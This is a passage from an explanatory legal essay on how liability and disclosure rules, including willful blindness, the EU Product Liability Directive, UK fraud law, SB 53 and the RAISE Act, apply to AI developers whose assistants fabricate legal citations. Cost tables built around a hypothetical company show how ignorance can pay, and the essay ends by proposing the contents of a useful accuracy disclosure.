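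Texas's consumer protection statute explicitly requires knowledge for some omissions. One provision covers a seller who fails to disclose information it knew at the time of the sale in order to bring about a purchase the customer wouldn't otherwise have made. If the invented company dropped its slogan and said nothing about obscure law, Texas might have to rely on this provision. It would then need to show that the company knew the 60% figure and kept quiet to make sales. The testers knew the figure but didn't sell anything, so the state would again look for the email to the head of marketing.

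## Liability and disclosure rules

A law that penalises a company only for what it knew, as Texas's rule on omissions does, gives the company a reason not to find out. A disclosure rule can have the same effect, because a developer that has to publish its test results may run fewer tests.

### Matching consequences to fault

Courts already vary the consequences of a wrong according to the defendant's state of mind. The table shows the rough consequences of each level of fault, mainly under American law. Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

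| Grade of fault | Example | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable error | The assistant misdescribes a real case, although the company took every reasonable precaution | None |
| Negligence | The company never tests the assistant on obscure law, as a careful developer would have done | Compensation |
| Recklessness | Executives know that 60% of answers on obscure law contain a fake case, and reject a $480-a-day check to save money | Compensation, and perhaps punitive damages |
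| Willful blindness | An executive strongly suspects a rate like that, forbids the testers to measure it, and tells law firms the assistant is reliable on obscure law | Liability for fraud, as if she had known |
| Knowledge with notice | The company confirms that *Harlow v. Pike* doesn't exist and tells customers it has removed the case, but lets the assistant go on citing it | Liability for fraud and, in a serious case, prosecution |

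The examples of willful blindness and knowledge with notice both include a reliability claim because fraud requires a representation by the company. If the company said nothing and let the assistant keep citing *Harlow v. Pike*, a plaintiff alleging fraud would have to show that the citation itself was the company's representation, which is premise 1. A negligence claim would be easier, and a court might add punitive damages because the company knew about the problem.

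### Dropping the search for intent

Proving the higher grades of fault is slow and expensive because a plaintiff has to discover what particular people knew and why they acted. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose judging the people who design and use AI by objective standards instead. A court would ask what a reasonable company would have done, regardless of what anyone at the defendant company was thinking. Ayres and Balkin worry that companies could otherwise escape liability by using programs, which have no intentions, to do work that people used to do.

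Ayres and Balkin think the law considers a speaker's state of mind mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the defendant understood the threatening effect of his words. Justice Kagan reasoned that people would otherwise censor themselves for fear of saying something illegal. A program has no freedom to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear.

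In defamation cases, Ayres and Balkin would compare a language model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. Its developer would have to choose training data carefully, filter harmful outputs, test the model and keep updating it. Under this approach, Starbuck would no longer have to show that a person at Google had actual malice. Walters would probably still have lost, because he offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently.

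This seems a good way to decide who pays compensation. The invented company could have spent $480 a day to prevent at least $150,000 a day in harm, and a jury can see, without reading anyone's email, that not doing so was unreasonable.

One objection is that fear of liability can lead a developer to restrict what its program says, even if the program itself can't feel that fear. If any careless falsehood about a senator could lead to a lawsuit, the developer's cheapest precaution might be to make the model refuse to discuss senators. Ayres and Balkin reply that free speech law generally gives listeners the same protection as speakers, so listeners' interests don't justify a special standard for AI. But this reply doesn't explain why people who want to read about a senator should get less protection when the text comes from a chatbot.

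An objective standard also leaves out differences that matter for punishment. A start-up that never thought of checking its citations and a company that removed accurate warning labels to protect its renewals might owe the same compensation, but only the second was trying to keep customers misinformed. Ayres and Balkin would also let courts presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. This presumption would go too far in fraud cases, because every foreseeable error would count as intended.

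*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes keeping the concept of intention but letting courts use a list of factors to attribute it to an AI system's conduct for particular legal purposes. Gervais and Nay don't think this requires giving AI systems legal personhood. Their approach may suit an AI agent that pursues a goal over many steps, but it is less useful for a fake citation, where the dispute is mostly about what the developer knew.

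### The EU's rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not negligent. The Directive treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial update can count as a new product.

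Only human beings can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm.

| Falsehood | Harm | Does the Directive cover this harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a safe dose of a drug, and the user is poisoned | Personal injury | Yes |
| A chatbot confirms a user's delusions, and the user needs treatment | Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| A chatbot gives the wrong command, which permanently deletes a user's family photos | Loss of personal data | Yes |
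| The invented company's assistant cites a fake case, and a judge fines the lawyer | Financial loss alone | No |
| An airline's chatbot misstates the refund policy | Financial loss alone | No |
| A search engine's AI says a solar company faces a lawsuit, and customers cancel | A company's lost sales | No |

So the Directive would not have helped Moffatt or Wolf River Electric, even if it had applied to them. They would have to rely on other laws, which the Directive leaves in place.

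Even when the Directive covers the harm, the product must be defective, and it is unclear whether a false answer can make it defective. The Directive's introductory text excludes "information", such as the content of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in 2021 that bad advice in a column didn't make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed it had a toxic reaction. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is like the column.

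The injured user could reply that software produces the answer by running, whereas a newspaper only prints what somebody wrote. Under the Directive, software can cause damage "through its execution", and manufacturers are responsible if they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. On this view, the defect is in the system, and the false answer is evidence of it. That seems the better reading for a product sold to recommend drug doses. It is less clearly right for a general chatbot, which many people use much like an encyclopedia.

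Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. An AI legal assistant that invents cases performs badly but is not usually unsafe, so the Directive is most relevant to falsehoods about medicine, machinery and other subjects where errors can cause physical harm.

Where the EU's Product Liability Directive applies, it gives developers little reason to stay ignorant. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but not by saying that it never looked. Member states can remove this defence for some products. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if the developer refuses. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works, and if technical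 complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that one is likely.

### Failing to prevent fraud

The UK still requires dishonesty for fraud but has made it easier to convict the company. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) explains the offence of failure to prevent fraud, which Parliament created in 2023. A large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or subsidiary commits fraud intending to benefit it, even if no senior manager knew. An organisation is large if it meets two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. The organisation has a defence if it can show it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

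One of the frauds covered is dishonestly making a false or misleading statement for gain, knowing that it "is or might be" untrue or misleading. This threshold is much lower than the high probability that willful blindness requires. WilmerHale imagines a finance director who approves an AI-drafted announcement that his company has won a contract, although he knows the negotiations aren't finished. He can't blame the AI, because he approved the text and the company published it. If the company had trained him on the limits of AI, the training would be evidence that he knew the draft might be wrong.

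Suppose the invented company is large enough and sells its assistant in Britain. If its marketers honestly believe their slogan and nobody else acts dishonestly, there is no fraud to prevent. But if a junior tester who knows the slogan is misleading tells the marketers it is fine in order to help sales, the company could be guilty because of what the tester did. Its best defence would be to show that it enforced a rule requiring somebody who has read the test results to approve every reliability claim. The offence therefore encourages companies to connect their testers and marketers. It doesn't cover the fake citations, because a model isn't a person who can commit fraud.

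American prosecutors have a harder task. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* says Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fire in a Pinto's fuel tank killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives knew the design was dangerous and kept it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. A California jury did convict Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents in which they had threatened people or other dogs, or got out of control. Several people had warned her about them, so, like a developer with notice, she knew of a specific danger and not just the general risk that dogs bite.

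In Tech Policy Press, Darryl Slabe proposes a new crime based on the British offence. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a certain threshold. The company would then be guilty unless it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe argues that damages only transfer money, whereas a conviction publicly condemns the company and allows a court to order changes, such as withdrawing a model. Slabe rejects criminal liability without a defence because convicting careful companies would weaken the condemnation that a conviction carries.

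Slabe wrote the proposal in response to AI agents that broke into other companies' computers. It might also suit a medical system that kills people by inventing drug doses, but it seems a poor fit for ordinary fabrications. Slabe describes it as essentially a negligence offence, so a conviction would show that the developer was careless but not that it deceived anyone.

### When ignorance pays

Suppose the invented company hasn't tested its assistant on obscure law, and its executives think there is a 50% chance the assistant has a serious weakness there. A test costs $1,000. If the weakness exists and 1 in 100 fake cases reaches court, lawyers lose about $153 million a year. Most of them never sue, so the company pays only $10 million in compensation. But if it knew about the weakness and did nothing, a court would add $20 million in punitive damages.

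The expected cost in the table allows for the 50% chance that there is no weakness, and includes the test.

| What the company does | Yearly cost if the weakness exists | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | $10 million | $5 million |
| Tests, and if necessary checks citations for $480 a day | $175,200 | $88,600 |
| Tests, and if necessary declines all questions on obscure law, losing $15 million in subscriptions | $15 million | $7.5 million |
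| Tests, and ignores any weakness it finds | $30 million | $15 million |

If the cheap check works, the company should test. But if it doesn't work and the company can fix the weakness only by declining the questions, the company saves an average of $2.5 million a year by not testing, because testing would force it to choose between losing $15 million in subscriptions and paying $30 million in damages. Yet declining the questions would leave lawyers about $80 million a year better off, even after subtracting the value of the sound answers they would lose.

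Ayres and Balkin's objective standard would remove this penalty for knowing. The company would owe $10 million whether or not it had tested, so testing would cost only $1,000 and might reveal a cheap fix. But if the only fix cost $15 million, the company would still rather pay the $10 million. Objective liability encourages expensive fixes only if companies pay for most of the harm they cause, which is unlikely when so few victims sue.

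### Making it pay to test

Willful blindness rules make ignorance riskier. In this example, the company is better off testing if a court is more than 25% likely to treat a company that didn't test as if it knew. But 50% may not count as a high probability, and simply not ordering a test probably isn't deliberate avoidance, so the doctrine deters companies more from cancelling a test than from never proposing one.

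A legislature could require the test. In September 2026 California's governor signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them, and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). If a similar law covered fabrication, the invented company could no longer choose not to know about the weakness. Once it knew, it would have its model decline the questions rather than risk the punitive damages.

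How well a testing requirement works depends largely on who designs the test. Under a badly written law, the company could comply by reporting only its 2% average. A detailed law would soon be out of date, and developers would train their models to pass the test it prescribed. Small developers would also find testing harder to afford. It seems reasonable to require testing for products sold for work such as law or medicine, but not for every chatbot that helps people write poems.

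A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some liability if it takes specified steps. Ayres and Balkin suggest one for copyright, under which an AI company that made enough effort to prevent copying would have a fair use defence. They compare it to a 2023 bill in Congress on AI and securities law, which would have imposed strict liability except on people who took reasonable steps to prevent violations.

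A safe harbour could protect developers from punitive damages if they measured their fabrication rates, published them and made reasonable fixes, though they would still owe compensation. Suppose the invented company puts a prominent notice beside every answer on obscure law. It loses $3 million in subscriptions, but lawyers catch more fake cases, so compensation falls to $4 million. With the safe harbour, the weakness costs the company $7 million if it exists. The expected cost is $3.5 million, and testing is cheaper than not testing. Without the safe harbour, the company might still face $20 million in punitive damages for the fake cases it knew would remain.

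If a safe harbour required a complete fix, the company in this example would still choose not to test rather than lose $15 million. Accepting any fix, however, would reward token efforts. An independent auditor could judge whether the developer had tested the kinds of question most likely to cause trouble and whether its fixes were reasonable. The protection should end if the developer ignores notice of a new problem, and it shouldn't cover false reliability claims.

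The best arrangement probably combines several rules. Objective liability would compensate victims without an inquiry into anyone's motives. The law would also require testing for the products where errors do the most damage, and offer a safe harbour to developers that voluntarily tested their other products. Courts would still need the willful blindness doctrine for a developer that designed its tests to miss errors it suspected.

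### What developers must disclose now

American laws on the largest AI models contain little about accuracy. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. They must publish a report giving the model's release date, languages and intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and a way to contact them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

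SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and, for the larger developers, whether they follow their own published safety framework. It therefore doesn't cover a claim like "citations you can trust". Lawmakers narrowed the ban to exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

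A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that companies may avoid the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk by not discussing that risk. Developers could likewise stay silent about their models' accuracy if a law punished misleading claims but required no disclosure. Requiring them to publish specified results would make silence less useful for avoiding liability.

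New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies California's reporting duties and its limits on misleading statements almost word for word. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but private individuals can't sue under the Act.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring disclosure about accuracy. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they tested their models and what they found, and give regulators this documentation on request. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The Commission can fine a developer that answers a formal request with misleading information. But the Act doesn't require developers to publish their test results. The accompanying voluntary code of practice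 includes a standard form for the documentation and encourages developers only to consider making it public.

The Act is stricter about "high-risk" systems, whose instructions must state their level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. These include tools that help judges research the law, but generally not the same tools when sold to lawyers. So the invented company might have to give an accuracy figure to a court but not to the lawyers who appear before it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

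American states have mostly required chatbots to disclose that they are chatbots. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Common Chatbot Provisions*, found this to be the main aim of transparency rules in state and federal chatbot bills. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) is typical in requiring AI companions to identify themselves as AI if a reasonable person might think they were human. It doesn't require them to warn about false answers.

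New York's governor vetoed a bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 934--A*, that would have required generative AI systems to display a clear notice that their outputs "may be inaccurate". A lawyer told Pluribus News that it would probably have been the first such law in the country (*N.Y. lawmakers pass chatbot disclosure requirement*). In 2024, Meta's AI falsely linked state lawmakers, including two of the bill's sponsors, to sexual harassment allegations, according to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*.

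Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill in November 2026. She objected that it applied to every generative AI system regardless of context, including those that produce art or fiction, and might violate free speech rights. The trade association CCIA (2026) had asked for a veto partly because it found the bill's definitions unclear. Campbell reports that Grok's warning is in its terms of service but that ChatGPT already displays such a notice, so the veto changes little for ChatGPT's users.

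General consumer protection law still forbids misleading claims about accuracy, and the penalties can be large. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about child safety on its platforms, which included claims that the company misled consumers. But none of these laws requires a developer to tell ordinary users how often its chatbot fabricates information.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

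A useful disclosure would help customers decide when to rely on an answer and when to check it. The table shows what the invented company could publish.

| Part of the disclosure | What the invented company could say |
|---|---|
| Rates by type of question | On obscure law, 60% of answers contain a fake case (probably between 57% and 63%). On other questions, 1.4% do (probably between 0.8% and 2.3%). |
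| Test method | In October we took 1,000 real questions of each type and looked up every citation by hand. We tested the version now on sale. |
| Known weak spots | Obscure law is the worst. The assistant also misdescribes some real cases, and we haven't measured how often. |
| Fixes tried | A more cautious version cut the rate on obscure law to 40% but declined a third of the questions. We don't use it. |
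| Channel for notice | Use the button beside any citation to report it. We check reports within three working days and publish the results every month. |

Separate rates reveal the weakness on obscure law that the 2% average hides. Disclosing the test method also helps, because different tests can give very different rates, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5. If the company hasn't measured something, it helps to say so, because a lawyer might otherwise assume there is no problem.

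The list of fixes would help customers and courts distinguish a developer that has tried to solve a problem from one that prefers to leave it alone. It would also reveal that a more cautious version exists, and some lawyers might ask for it. Developers can report what a fix achieved without revealing the technical details, which they may reasonably want to keep secret.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a way to contact the developer, but they don't require anyone to investigate reports. A better rule would set a deadline for checking a report and treat a message sent through the official channel as notice to the people who can correct the problem. Someone in Starbuck's position could then more easily show that his warnings had reached the right department.

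A general chatbot answers so many kinds of questions that its developer can't publish a fabrication rate for each one. A disclosure duty could cover the uses the developer advertises, the serious weaknesses it has already found, and a few subjects where errors are especially harmful. A model bill from EPIC (2026) would make companies publish key safety measures for their chatbots, and these could include fabrication rates.

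Developers may also fear that an honest disclosure will make their product look worse than a rival's. A common test would help, as long as companies could also publish their own results. Limiting the rule to products sold as sources of fact would answer much of Hochul's objection, since it wouldn't apply to a program that writes fiction. Such a rule should be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a duty to admit to ideological bias, because a measured error rate is factual.

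### Should "may be inaccurate" be enough?

Judge Cason gave general warnings great weight in *Walters*. The FTC's proposed policy would require more prominent disclosures when a model's behaviour contradicts what users expect. The better test is whether a warning gives users the information they need to protect themselves.

Suppose a lawyer is writing an internal memo. Looking up a citation takes $25 worth of time, and relying on a fake case would cost $500. Skipping the check makes sense if the chance of a fake case is 2%, for an expected loss of $10, but not if the chance is 60%, for an expected loss of $300. A notice that answers "may be inaccurate" is true in both situations, so it doesn't help the lawyer decide whether to check. A lawyer who has mostly asked routine questions will probably assume that the risk is low.

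A general warning therefore shouldn't excuse a serious weakness that the developer has measured and can describe. It should still count somewhat in the developer's favor when reasonable testing hasn't revealed the problem, because "may be inaccurate" is then an honest summary of what the developer knows. If courts gave general warnings no weight, developers might warn users about every conceivable error, and people would stop reading the warnings.

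The New York bill could have made this problem worse. Every system would have displayed much the same notice, however often it fabricated. A developer that knew of a weakness in its system could also have argued in court that it had given the warning the state required. A legislature that requires a general notice should therefore specify that displaying it is no defence to a claim about a specific weakness the developer knew of.

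Even a specific warning won't always be enough. Ayres and Balkin reject the idea that a warning can make up for an unsafe design, as does the European Union. If the hypothetical company can't reliably detect fake cases, a warning about obscure law may be the best it can do. But if it can easily check the citations, it should remove the fake ones rather than leave each lawyer to find them.
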